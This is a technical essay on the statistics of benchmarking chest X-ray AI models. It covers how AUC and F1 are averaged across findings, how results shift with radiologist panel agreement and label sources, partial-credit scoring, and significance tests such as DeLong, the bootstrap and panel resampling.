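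A simple average keeps common findings from dominating the score, but it also gives the noisiest result as much weight as the others. CheXzero's confidence interval for consolidation on CheXpert runs from 0.823 to 0.947, more than twice as wide as the one for effusion. Weighting by frequency gives a more stable average, but frequency is a poor guide to importance. A pneumothorax, for example, is much less common than an enlarged heart and often more urgent. Weights based on the harm of missing each finding would be more relevant to patients, but whoever chose them would have to justify them.

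### Images with one finding or several

Some tests use images with a single labelled finding, which avoids averaging over separate yes-or-no questions. *Eye-gaze Guided Multi-modal Alignment for Medical Representation Learning* (2024) describes one called CheXpert 5x200, which has 200 images for each of the five competition findings. The model compares each image with text descriptions of all five and picks the closest match. The paper also uses an 8x200 set, which drops consolidation and adds pneumonia, pneumothorax, fracture and "no finding".

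The 5x200 images can't have come from CheXpert's test set, where only about 30 of the 500 studies are positive for consolidation. The validation set has only 200 studies. Most of the labels must therefore come from radiology reports, so results on 5x200 are not measured against the consensus of a five-radiologist panel.

Choosing among five findings is also a different task from deciding whether each is present. For example, a model might give these scores to two images.

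| Image | Score for oedema | Score for effusion | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows only oedema | 0.30 | 0.20 | Oedema, correct |
| Shows only effusion | 0.35 | 0.50 | Effusion, correct |

The model chooses correctly both times, so its accuracy on a single-finding test is 100%. But the image without oedema has the higher oedema score, so this pair counts against the model's AUC for oedema. A model can do well at comparing findings within an image and still be poor at comparing images for the same finding.

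This may be what happened to GLoRIA, whose developers introduced the 5x200 test. The model learns by matching whole X-rays, and regions within them, to the words of reports. Tiu and colleagues ran the published model on the full CheXpert test set, where an image can have several findings or none, and got an average AUC of 0.534 over the five findings. That is barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing, although an accuracy of 0.534 on the 5x200 test would be well above the 0.20 expected from guessing there.

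A different way of turning GLoRIA's matches into scores might have raised its AUC, so the low AUC does not prove that GLoRIA learned little about X-rays. CheXzero scores each finding separately, which suits a test with several findings per image. Tiu and colleagues note that making the findings compete is less reasonable when an image can have more than one.

*Local Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Recognition* (2023) also tested the public version of GLoRIA on the CheXpert test set, but averaged over all 14 labels. Its average is therefore not comparable with 0.534 either, although both come from the same model and test set.

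### CheXzero on CheXpert and PadChest

Scores from two datasets can be hard to compare even when the model and the names of the findings are the same. The table gives CheXzero's AUC for the five findings, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Finding | CheXpert | PadChest | PadChest minus CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.816 (0.777 to 0.852) | 0.798 (0.780 to 0.817) | −0.018 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.906 (0.876 to 0.930) | 0.898 (0.894 to 0.903) | −0.008 |
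| Consolidation | 0.892 (0.823 to 0.947) | 0.871 (0.851 to 0.888) | −0.021 |
| Oedema | 0.897 (0.864 to 0.928) | 0.961 (0.946 to 0.974) | +0.064 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.932 (0.906 to 0.955) | 0.958 (0.953 to 0.963) | +0.026 |
| Average | 0.889 | 0.897 | +0.008 |

The first three differences are well within the uncertainty of the CheXpert results. The difference for oedema is too large to attribute to chance, but it does not show that CheXzero detects oedema better in Spanish patients.

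CheXpert's labels come from a panel of five who read the images, while PadChest's come from a single radiologist's report on each study. PadChest also classes oedema as a differential diagnosis. A radiologist in Alicante who knew that the patient had heart failure may have written "oedema" mostly for clear cases, which are easier for a model to rank, while CheXpert's panel had to decide on every faint one.

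The negative images differ as well. About 34% of PadChest studies are normal, whereas the software marked "no finding" on 9% of CheXpert's training studies. If CheXzero ranks an image with oedema above a normal one 99% of the time, replacing a third of CheXpert's negatives with normal images would alone raise the model's AUC from 0.897 to 0.928, closing about half of the observed gap.

Tiu and colleagues take the results on the two datasets as evidence that biases specific to one hospital do not prevent CheXzero from detecting important findings. The high scores at both hospitals support that. But similar averages can hide differences that cancel out, such as harder patients at one hospital and more lenient labels at the other. To separate these causes, the same radiologists would need to label a sample from each hospital, using the same instructions and without knowing where the images came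 from. Any remaining gap could still come from differences between the patients or the X-ray machines, but it would be unlikely to come from differences in labelling.

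## Scoring by level of reader agreement, or leaving out disputed images

An ordinary average gives an image that split the panel 3-2 the same weight as one on which all five readers agreed. To avoid this, researchers can score disputed images separately, leave them out, or give partial credit for either answer.

### Scores for each vote split

To score a finding by reader agreement, researchers group the test images by the panel's vote split (3-2, 4-1 or 5-0), regardless of whether the majority marked the finding present or absent. They then score the model and the comparison readers within each group. The panel can be unanimous about one finding in an image and split on another, so each finding needs its own groups. Researchers should report the number of images and positives with every score, because F1 depends on prevalence, which can differ greatly between groups.

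*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* applies this method to the three comparison readers and four general-purpose AI models on CheXpert's 500 test studies. The models are Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers gave each model an image and asked whether the patient had the condition. The table shows F1 for three of the nine labels they tested.

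| Finding and vote | Images | Positive | Readers | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices, 3-2 | 50 | 29 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Support devices, 4-1 | 105 | 74 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Support devices, 5-0 | 345 | 158 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| **Support devices, all** | **500** | **261** | **0.93** | **0.78** | **0.78** |
| Lung opacity, 3-2 | 106 | 55 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
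| Lung opacity, 4-1 | 125 | 67 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Lung opacity, 5-0 | 269 | 142 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| **Lung opacity, all** | **500** | **264** | **0.86** | **0.81** | **0.83** |
| Cardiomegaly, 3-2 | 142 | 72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Cardiomegaly, 4-1 | 196 | 73 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Cardiomegaly, 5-0 | 162 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| **Cardiomegaly, all** | **500** | **151** | **0.68** | **0.66** | **0.58** |

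For support devices, the readers and the models score about the same on images where the panel split 3-2, but the readers score much higher where the panel was unanimous. The paper's explanation is that nobody can score well on images that divide experts, so disputed images make a weak model look as good as a radiologist. It recommends reporting results by vote split whenever the experts' own scores are not high.

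The support devices result is solid, because the unanimous group has 158 positives and 187 negatives. Gemini 3 was wrong on about 97 of these images and the average reader on about seven. The published scores imply that nearly all of Gemini 3's errors were false alarms. It reported a device on roughly half of the images where all five panel members had seen none. The question did not define a support device, so Gemini 3 may have counted things the readers ignored, such as heart-monitor leads on the skin.

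### Small groups and rare positives

The cardiomegaly result is much weaker because only six of the 162 unanimous images are positive. Gemini 3 trails the readers by 0.02 in F1 overall but by 0.35 on these 162 images, which the paper presents as a weakness not visible in the overall score. The published scores imply that Gemini 3 found four of the six positives and raised 13 false alarms. Finding the other two would have raised its F1 on these images from 0.35 to 0.48.

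The gap is smaller when measured by accuracy. Gemini 3 trails the readers by six percentage points overall and by seven on unanimous images, so grouping the images adds little to the overall result. Merging the 4-1 and 5-0 groups gives 79 positives and F1 scores of about 0.71 for the readers and 0.65 for Gemini 3. Most of the 0.35 gap in F1 therefore comes from having so few positives, because a handful of false alarms then lowers F1 sharply.

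F1 and accuracy can both be misleading when a group has few positives. On the unanimous cardiomegaly images, Gemini 3.1 had an F1 of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0.96, because it missed all six positives and raised at most one false alarm. Gemini 3 had a higher F1 but a lower accuracy, 0.91. For consolidation, the unanimous group has 330 images and only one positive, which all four models missed. Researchers should report sensitivity and specificity with their counts for such groups, or merge the groups with the 4-1 images.

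The pattern does not hold for every finding either. On atelectasis, GPT-5.1 was furthest behind on the 3-2 images, with an F1 of 0.49 against the readers' 0.66. On unanimous images, its F1 was 0.70 against their 0.74, and its accuracy was slightly higher than theirs. The comparison also left out CheXzero and other models trained specifically on chest X-rays, so it can't show whether CheXzero has a similar weakness despite its near-equal average.

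### Can disputed images rank two models?

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* also compares Gemini 2.5 with its successor, Gemini 3. Averaged over the nine labels, Gemini 3 has the higher F1 on unanimous images, 0.48 against 0.39. On images where readers split 3-2, Gemini 2.5 has the higher F1, 0.59 against 0.53. The paper treats this as evidence that disputed images can make a weaker model look better.

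The reversal depends on the measure and on one label. Gemini 2.5 answered "present" readily, marking cardiomegaly on about half of the hearts that the whole panel considered normal. This barely lowers its F1 on the 3-2 images, where, for several findings, about half the labels are positive. A model that always answered "present" would get an F1 of about 0.67 on those findings. Gemini 3 has the higher accuracy on the 3-2 images too, at 0.61 compared with 0.48 for Gemini 2.5.

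On images where the readers split 3-2, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.05 for enlarged cardiomediastinum and Gemini 2.5 had 0.62. Without this label, the two models are level at 0.59. Gemini 2.5 was also better at this label on unanimous images, so disagreement among the readers did not cause its lead.

The same paper reports results from a much larger language test, in which people and models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four language models had accuracies between 0.50 and 0.61 on 1,599 items where only three of five people agreed, and between 0.69 and 0.89 on 5,759 unanimous items. The gap between the best and worst models was about half as wide on the disputed items, but the ranking of all four was the same. A researcher may therefore still be able to rank models with enough disputed images, but CheXpert has only 24 to 163 of them per label.

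Results for skin diagnosis are mixed. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) compared an AI system with dermatologists on two datasets. The score was the share of cases in which the top three answers included the reference diagnosis.

| How the panel of three voted | First dataset: AI | First dataset: dermatologists | Second dataset: AI | Second dataset: dermatologists |
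|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 82% | 92% | 72% | 95% |
| Two agreed | 75% | 75% | 76% | 87% |
| None agreed | 63% | 62% | 62% | 73% |

In the first dataset, the dermatologists' lead disappeared on cases where the panel disagreed, as happened with support devices. In the second, it shrank but was still 11 points on cases where no two panel members agreed, so a difference can still be measurable in disputed cases.

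### Why agreed images can favour the readers

Grouping images by how well radiologists agree also selects the images on which other radiologists are likely to do well. The model gets no such help. Suppose that CT later provides the right answer for 100 X-rays. Radiologists always read 60 of them correctly, and on the other 40 each has an independent 60% chance of being right. A model is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Scored against a panel of five, the results would be:

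| | True accuracy | Measured on all images | Measured on unanimous images | Measured on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84% | 81% | 98% | 53% |
| Model | 90% | 80% | 89% | 63% |

The model is more accurate than the radiologist, but scoring only the unanimous images would make it look less accurate. Its lead on the disputed images is real here, but a model that shared the panel's mistakes could produce the same results. Panel mistakes are an unlikely explanation for Gemini 3's false alarms on support devices, since five radiologists would rarely all overlook a pacemaker. They are a more plausible explanation for subtle findings such as small nodules.

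Disputed images also matter to patients, because a hospital has to report on every image and a second opinion is probably most useful where radiologists disagree. The CheXpert panel disagreed about cardiomegaly on 338 of 500 studies, including 145 of the 151 it labelled positive, so the unanimous group mostly tests whether a model can recognise a normal heart. If a test builder can afford CT or ultrasound evidence for only some patients, the disputed images are a good choice, along with a sample of the unanimous ones to catch errors the whole panel shared.

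### REVEAL-CXR: keeping only the agreed images

Some test builders remove disputed images. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes REVEAL-CXR, a test set the team built for the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). They started with 13,735 X-rays and their reports. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from the reports, and a smaller language model matched these to 12 labels. The team then sampled 1,000 X-rays that had at least one label.

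Seventeen chest radiologists from ten institutions reviewed the sample, with three assigned to each image. They saw the image and the suggested labels but not the report or each other's answers. Each chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree" for the whole list of labels. An image passed if at least two of the three chose "Agree All", and 381 images passed.

From these, the team kept all 123 images with a less common finding, such as a pneumothorax or a lung nodule, and added the 77 remaining images with the most findings. It published 100 of the 200 and held back the rest for RSNA to test models on.

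In the RSNA Benchmarks project, three radiologists reviewed every study, but only two had to accept the labels. The project's web page, *Publications* (2026), instead gives the standard as "at least three independent confirmations per study". The dataset records whether two or all three radiologists accepted the labels, so a researcher can score the two groups separately.

Filtering makes it less likely that a wrong label lowers a model's score. The hidden half also prevents developers from tuning a model to the answers, as they now can with CheXpert's test set. However, nobody learns how a model performs on the 619 rejected images. Radiologists were told to choose "Agree Mostly" when a label was plausible but the finding was subtle, such as a faint nodule. Wei and colleagues later merged this answer with "Disagree" because the radiologists had not used the two consistently. The filter therefore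 tends to remove faint nodules, which are among the findings a radiologist might most want help with.

The filter also removes some easy images. If a patient had an obvious effusion and an obvious pneumothorax but the software listed only the effusion, the radiologists should have rejected the list. The filter then removed the image even if all three agreed on the correction. It therefore selects both for clear images and for images whose reports the software processed correctly.

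Leaving out disputed images can change a test substantially. In CheXpert, keeping only the images with a unanimous vote on cardiomegaly would raise the comparison readers' average accuracy from 0.81 to 0.98 and cut the positives from 151 to six.

Every image in REVEAL-CXR needed at least one label to enter the sample, so the dataset has no normal chests and can't be used to measure how often a model raises a false alarm on a healthy patient. Airspace opacity was present in 85% of the final annotations for the reviewed sample, so a model that always answered "present" would have an F1 of 0.92 for that finding. By contrast, hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest) and enlarged lymph nodes each appear on fewer than ten of the 200 images.

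A filter can also make a test harder. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) starts with 318 cases that three dermatologists had labelled. The researchers could use only the 78 for which they could reliably reconstruct which dermatologist had given which diagnoses. Compared with the 240 excluded cases, these had more possible diagnoses per case, and the dermatologists were less confident about them. Anyone who filters a test set should likewise compare the cases they kept with those they removed.

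### What suggested labels do to the votes

Wei and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's labels to save time and help them avoid omissions. But all three readers of an image saw the same suggestion, which could sway them in the same direction even though they worked separately. Suppose an image has a harmless shadow that each reader, unprompted, would call a nodule 10% of the time. A majority of the three would then call it a nodule on 3% of such images. If the suggestion "lung nodule" raises each reader's chance to 40%, the majority would do so on 35%.

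The radiologists did not approve everything, since most of the lists failed, but that doesn't show how many wrong labels they accepted. To find out, the team could ask other radiologists to label a sample without suggestions, or add some wrong labels and count how many the readers accept.

The agreement figures are also inflated, because each radiologist was compared with a majority of three that included their own vote. Wei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.622 for whether a list deserved "Agree All", which they call substantial. But three people tossing coins would each match their own majority 75% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, that gives a kappa of 0.5.

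The kappa between two radiologists can be estimated from the published figures:

- If readers chose "Agree All" about 40% of the time, a kappa of 0.622 means that each matched the majority on about 82% of images.
- One reader in three is outvoted whenever the vote is 2-1, so about 54% of the images must have split that way.
- Two readers agree on all of the remaining 46%, and a third of the time on the 2-1 images, which comes to 64%.
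- Chance agreement is about 52%, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

Accepting a whole list is a demanding test, because one doubtful label is enough for a reader to reject it. For single findings, Wei and colleagues report kappas from 0.484 for airspace opacity to 0.809 for hiatal hernia. These kappas also compare each reader with a majority that includes that reader, and readers who accepted the same suggested list automatically agreed on every finding. The skin benchmark avoids the first problem by scoring each dermatologist against a reference that excludes them.

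### Giving partial credit for either answer

A researcher can instead keep every image and account for uncertainty in the labels when scoring the model. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) treat the panel's votes as evidence of what experts in general would say. They generate many sets of labels compatible with the votes, score the model against each set and average the results.

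For a yes-or-no finding, the calculation starts from the assumption that, before any votes, the share of radiologists who would answer "present" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After five votes, the probability that most radiologists would agree with the panel's majority is 66% for a 3-2 vote, 89% for 4-1 and 98% for 5-0. A model's credit is that probability if it gives the majority's answer, and one minus that probability if it gives the other.

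Suppose two models each get one of three images wrong.

| Panel's vote | Credit for model A | Credit for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 0.98 | 0.02 (wrong) |
| 4-1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3-2 | 0.34 (wrong) | 0.66 |
| **Average** | **0.74** | **0.52** |

Both models have an ordinary accuracy of 67%. The adjusted score is higher for model A because its mistake was on an image where the panel was nearly split. The difference between a right and a wrong answer is 0.31 on a 3-2 image and 0.97 on a unanimous one, so 3-2 images still count, but only about a third as much as unanimous ones. On CheXpert's cardiomegaly votes, a model that matched every published label would score 0.85 by this method instead of 1.

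Stutz and colleagues applied the idea to photographs of skin conditions, with 419 possible diagnoses. In one case, six dermatologists mostly wavered between haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Model A's top three answers included haemangioma but not melanoma, while model B's included both. If only haemangioma counted as correct, both models would get full marks, but the adjusted scores were 0.70 for model A and 1.00 for model B.

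The leading diagnosis was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of the dataset's cases. A model's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible set of labels Stutz and colleagues used, enough to matter to a developer choosing between models two points apart. The ranking of the models also changed when they required the second and third diagnoses to match.

The result depends on how much weight each vote gets. Counting every vote in the small example twice would raise the 3-2 probability from 66% to 73%, and with unlimited trust in the readers the method gives ordinary accuracy. Stutz and colleagues report scores for a range of settings because they see no reliable way to choose one. A second panel can at least rule out extreme settings. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) reports that, in the skin dataset Stutz and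 colleagues used, two panels of three dermatologists agreed on the main diagnosis 71% of the time and two single dermatologists 58%, which makes nearly complete trust in one panel hard to defend.

Adding readers can establish what most experts think, but it can't add information to an image. If 60% of all radiologists would call a shadow consolidation, the majority of a large enough panel will almost certainly answer "present", and the adjusted score will then give "absent" almost no credit. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most disputed skin cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a few cases to mistakes.

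For images like these, a model's probability can be scored against each reader's vote. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the votes, with "present" as 1 and "absent" as 0, so lower is better. On an image with three votes for "present" and two for "absent", the scores are:

| Model's probability of "present" | Ordinary result at a threshold of 0.5 | Brier score |
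|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Wrong | 0.26 |
| 0.60 | Right | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | Right | 0.39 |

When 60% of readers vote "present", the best possible answer is 0.60. An answer of 0.45 scores nearly as well, while 0.99 scores worst of the three even though it agrees with the majority. This scoring method suits a model whose probabilities doctors will see, but a good score means only that the model predicts the readers' opinions well.

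*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* argues that no scoring rule can make disputed images good at separating experts from guessers. This is largely right for a small test, because partial credit adds no information about which answer is correct. But partial credit does prevent a run of lucky guesses on images where readers split 3-2 from outweighing errors on clear ones. Neither partial credit nor the Brier score helps when every reader on the panel misses the same finding.

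## Deciding whether one model beats another

Tiu and colleagues report mean AUCs over the five competition findings on CheXpert's test set: 0.931 for DAM (Deep AUC Maximization, the best model in Stanford's competition), 0.902 for DenseNet-121 (a standard image-recognition network) and 0.889 for CheXzero. They give no confidence intervals for these means.

The choice of findings can reverse the order of two models, as it does for CheXzero and CheXNet on PadChest, and so can scoring only disputed images. Even when researchers fix both choices in advance, chance affects the difference between two scores in three ways:

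- **Patients:** another 500 patients would have given other scores.
- **Readers:** another panel would have set some labels differently.
- **Training and tuning:** a second training run, or another choice of saved version or threshold, would have produced a slightly different model.

### Error from the sample of patients

Two models tested on the same patients share much of their sampling error. If the sample happens to include many faint effusions, both scores drop. Researchers should therefore calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the scores, because comparing the two models' separate intervals ignores this shared error.

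For effusion, Tiu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.932 (0.906 to 0.955) for CheXzero and 0.953 (0.935 to 0.969) for MoCo-CXR, a model trained with all of CheXpert's labels. The intervals overlap, but the difference could still be significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the interval for the difference of 0.021 would run from about −0.009 to 0.051. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would run from about 0.006 to 0.036, and MoCo-CXR would be significantly better.

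The DeLong test measures this correlation from the models' scores on each image:

1. For each positive image, calculate the share of negative images that each model ranks below it, and subtract one model's share from the other's.
2. For each negative image, do the same with the share of positive images that each model ranks above it.
3. Calculate the standard error of the AUC difference from how much these image-by-image differences vary:

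standard error = √(variance across positives / number of positives + variance across negatives / number of negatives)

The difference in AUC is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

The formula shows why it is hard to compare models on rare findings. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 across positives and 0.10 across negatives. With 30 positives and 470 negatives, roughly the numbers for consolidation in CheXpert, the standard error is 0.028, and 97% of the variance comes from the 30 positives. One model's lead would have to exceed 0.054 to be significant. With effusion's 105 positives, a lead of just over 0.030 would be enough.

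CheXzero's published interval for consolidation (0.823 to 0.947) is about 2.5 times as wide as the one for effusion (0.906 to 0.955). Intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making the consolidation interval as narrow as the effusion one would take about 6.4 times as many patients, or 3,200. Even a larger test set may contain few positive cases. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) tests on 1,349 studies, but only 36 are positive for consolidation.

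The paired bootstrap is slower than the DeLong test but also works for F1, MCC and averages over several findings. A computer draws 500 patients at random, with replacement, from the original 500, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It scores both models on this sample, records the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval.

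Random sampling should be by patient, not by image or study, because two X-rays of the same person are not independent. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* samples this way from the 1,136 patients behind its 1,349 studies.

A paired interval can be narrow. *Chest X-ray Bench*, a set of 43 models that Ma'moun Yosef released in 2026, includes a blend of six models with a mean AUC of 0.913 on CheXpert's test set. That is 0.0103 higher than the blend's best member, with an interval of 0.0022 to 0.0186. The interval is narrow partly because the blend includes that member and so makes many of the same errors.

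Rajpurkar and colleagues used wider intervals to allow for testing 14 findings at once. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a study of tuberculosis screening, instead applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its 48 DeLong tests. This correction limits the expected share of significant results for which there is no real difference.

### What three averages can show

Without each model's scores for each image, nobody can run a paired test on the means of 0.931, 0.902 and 0.889, but the uncertainty in their differences can be estimated roughly. CheXzero's intervals for the five findings imply that its mean has a standard error between 0.009, if the errors on the findings are independent, and 0.019, if they are perfectly correlated. The table assumes a standard error of 0.012 for all three models and shows the interval for each difference at three levels of correlation between the models' errors.

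| Comparison | Difference | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM minus CheXzero | 0.042 | 0.009 to 0.075 | 0.018 to 0.066 | 0.027 to 0.057 |
| DAM minus DenseNet-121 | 0.029 | −0.004 to 0.062 | 0.005 to 0.053 | 0.014 to 0.044 |
| DenseNet-121 minus CheXzero | 0.013 | −0.020 to 0.046 | −0.011 to 0.037 | −0.002 to 0.028 |

DAM's lead over CheXzero is probably too large to be explained by which patients were sampled. Its lead over DenseNet-121 probably is too, because models tested on the same images usually have correlated errors. It is unclear whether DenseNet-121 or CheXzero is better. Tiu and colleagues also write that CheXzero outperforms MoCo-CXR on the mean, but that lead is only 0.005.

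Small leads like these are common in medical imaging. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 126 image classification papers from a leading 2023 conference. The median test set had 500 images, as many as CheXpert's test set has studies, and the median gain in accuracy was 0.01. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% ran a significance test.

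A gain of 0.01 in accuracy on 500 images means that one model got five more images right than the other. Suppose the first model alone is right on 22 images, the second alone is right on 17, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. If a coin toss decided which model was right on each of those 39 images, the first model would be right on at least 22 of them about a quarter of the time.

Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that showing a gain of 0.01 requires at least 4,000 images, eight times as many. By their calculation, in 86% of the papers there was more than a 5% chance that the winning method was not really better, and in 58% there was more than a 30% chance. Papers rarely report how often two models are right on the same images, so the researchers had to assume this, but their conclusion held across the range of values they tried.

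### Error from training and tuning

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a neural network, such as the order of the images. *Chest X-ray Bench* includes three models that differ only in their seed. Their mean AUCs on CheXpert's test set are 0.864, 0.880 and 0.885, with a standard deviation of about 0.011. If this spread is typical, two models trained the same way with different seeds would often differ by more than the 0.013 gap between DenseNet-121 and CheXzero.

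Validation data are also unreliable for choosing between similar models. Of the six models in the blend, the one with the highest AUC on CheXpert's validation set came fifth on the test set, and the one with the lowest came first. The six validation scores were all between 0.893 and 0.898, so their order was mostly noise.

Averaging ten versions of CheXzero gives a mean AUC of 0.889 on the test set, compared with 0.878 for the single version that did best on the validation set. A team that compares an average of ten versions of its model with a single version of a rival's may be measuring the benefit of averaging.

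For F1 and MCC, a bootstrap that keeps each model's threshold fixed omits the uncertainty from choosing that threshold. Researchers can include it by also resampling the validation patients and choosing the thresholds again in every round.

### Rescoring the models under 56 panels

Changing the reference standard can reverse the ranking of two models. Fytas and colleagues scored several models for atelectasis on the Boston X-rays. Against labels that radiologists read from the images, D-POOL had an AUC of 0.74 and D-PC 0.72. Against labels taken from the findings section of the reports, D-PC had 0.67 and D-POOL 0.59. The two models' intervals overlap in both cases, so confirming either lead would require a paired test.

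Swapping one image-reading panel for another is a smaller change, and CheXpert's eight test readers make it possible to measure. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) identifies the five panel members as readers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the three comparison readers as 4, 6 and 8. Five readers can be chosen from eight in 56 ways. A researcher who has the eight sets of answers can:

1. list all 56 panels
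2. set the labels by majority vote for each panel
3. score both models against each set of labels
4. count the panels under which each model leads, and record the size of every lead.

In a hypothetical example, models A and B read 100 images for one finding. They give the same answer on 97, so the difference in their measured accuracy depends only on how a panel labels the other three, where A answers "present" and B answers "absent".

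| Image | Readers who answer "present" | Panels that label it positive (of 56) |
|---|---|---|
| First | All except reader 8 | 56 |
| Second | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 28 |
| Third | 1, 2 and 5 | 10 |

The official panel of readers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 labels all three images positive, so A beats B by three percentage points. Only seven of the 56 panels give that result. Another 24 put A ahead by one point, and the remaining 25 put B ahead by one point. A leads under 31 of the 56 panels, so the official result depends heavily on who was on the panel.

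The count is not a p-value. Any two of the 56 panels share at least two readers, so a lead under all 56 is weaker evidence than a lead under 56 independent panels would be. The eight readers may also share habits that other radiologists don't have.

Three of the readers who labelled the validation set also sat on the official panel. Grouping the 56 panels by how many of these three they include can show whether a model's lead depends on them. Ten panels include all three, 30 include two, 15 include one, and one includes none. If the lead shrinks as panels include fewer of them, tuning on their labels may have helped the model.

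Researchers can't also use these 56 panels to compare the models with the three comparison readers, because every panel except the official one includes at least one of those readers. To compare a model with reader 4, for example, they could score both against the 21 possible panels drawn from the other seven readers. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* likewise leaves each panel member's own vote out of the labels used to assess that member.

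### Resampling patients and readers together

The paired bootstrap measures how much the result depends on the choice of patients, and comparing the 56 panels measures how much it depends on the choice of readers. To combine them, a researcher draws a new sample of patients and a new panel in each round, labels those patients by the panel's majority vote, and scores both models. If each model has several training runs, the researcher can also draw one run of each at random. After about 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences between the two models' scores gives an interval that accounts for all of these sources of error.

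Suppose model A leads model B by 0.022, with a standard error of 0.010 from the sample of patients and 0.008 from the choice of radiologists on the panel. Counting only the patient error, the 95% interval is 0.002 to 0.042, which excludes zero, so the lead looks significant. Counting both, the standard error is √(0.010² + 0.008²) = 0.013 and the interval is −0.003 to 0.047, which includes zero. Adding patients would mainly reduce the patient error, because a lenient radiologist is lenient on every image.

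Drawing five different readers each time gives realistic panels, but the panels share so many readers that they understate how much an entirely new panel might differ. For a simple average of readers' answers, the spread would be only about 60% of what it should be. Allowing the same reader to be drawn more than once avoids most of that problem, but about 80% of such panels give at least one reader two or more votes, which makes the labels noisier than those of a real panel of five. If a lead holds up under both methods, the choice between them doesn't matter.

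### Recent results on CheXpert and PadChest

Three recent sources show how hard it is to compare published scores. *RadZero* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *SentZero* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describe "zero-shot" models, which, like CheXzero, learn from reports and then look for a finding based on a text description of it. The models in *Chest X-ray Bench* learned instead from CheXpert's training labels.

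| Source | Test images and labels | Findings | Mean AUC | Interval | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | CheXpert test set, 500 patients, panel of five | 5 | 0.900 | None | Copied from an earlier paper |
| Park and colleagues | PadChest, 39,053 images, physician-coded reports | 192 | 0.841 | None | Copied from an earlier paper |
| Yoon and colleagues | CheXpert test set, 500 patients, panel of five | 5 | 0.904 | None | Mostly match earlier papers' figures |
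| Yoon and colleagues | PadChest, 39,053 images, physician-coded reports | 192 | 0.861 | None | Mostly match earlier papers' figures |
| *Chest X-ray Bench* | CheXpert test set, 668 images scored singly, panel of five | 5 | 0.913 | Only for the blend's lead | Yosef's own models, trained the same way |

The two CheXpert rows for zero-shot models use the same patients, findings and labels, so they are comparable in principle, but a difference of 0.004 is far too small to rank the models. The two PadChest rows are also comparable with each other. With 39,053 images, their difference of 0.020 is less likely to be due to which patients were sampled, though the average includes very rare findings.

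The *Chest X-ray Bench* row isn't comparable with the others because its models had access to labelled examples from Stanford and Yosef scored every image separately. The page lists all 668 images as frontal, but 668 is the test set's total, which includes side views.

Two other recent sources use different tests. *AlphaRAD* (2026) tests on all 14 CheXpert labels, using its own split of the dataset instead of the official test set. Dong and colleagues ranked the entries to the CXR-LT 2026 competition by mean average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Average precision depends on prevalence, so readers can't compare it directly with an AUC.

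### Copied baselines

A baseline copied from another paper may come from a different setup. CARZero, an earlier zero-shot model, has a published mean AUC of 0.923 on CheXpert, higher than RadZero's. When Park and colleagues trained CARZero's method with their own settings and image encoder (the part of a model that turns an image into numbers), it scored 0.889. The closest version of RadZero, which used images of the same size, scored higher, at 0.903. The retrained version is the fairer test of CARZero's method, but Park and colleagues may not have tuned it as carefully as its developers did.

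Other models' scores vary even more.

| Model | One mean AUC on CheXpert's five findings | Another |
|---|---|---|
| CheXzero | 0.889 (Tiu and colleagues) | 0.56 (*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*) |
| GLoRIA | 0.750 (Park and colleagues) | 0.534 (Tiu and colleagues) |

*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) ran every model with the same image preparation and label mapping, and offers its scores only as context. A single setup can be wrong for a model that needs its images or text in a particular form. CheXzero's AUC of 0.56 is so far below its published result that it probably reflects the setup more than the model or the choice of images.

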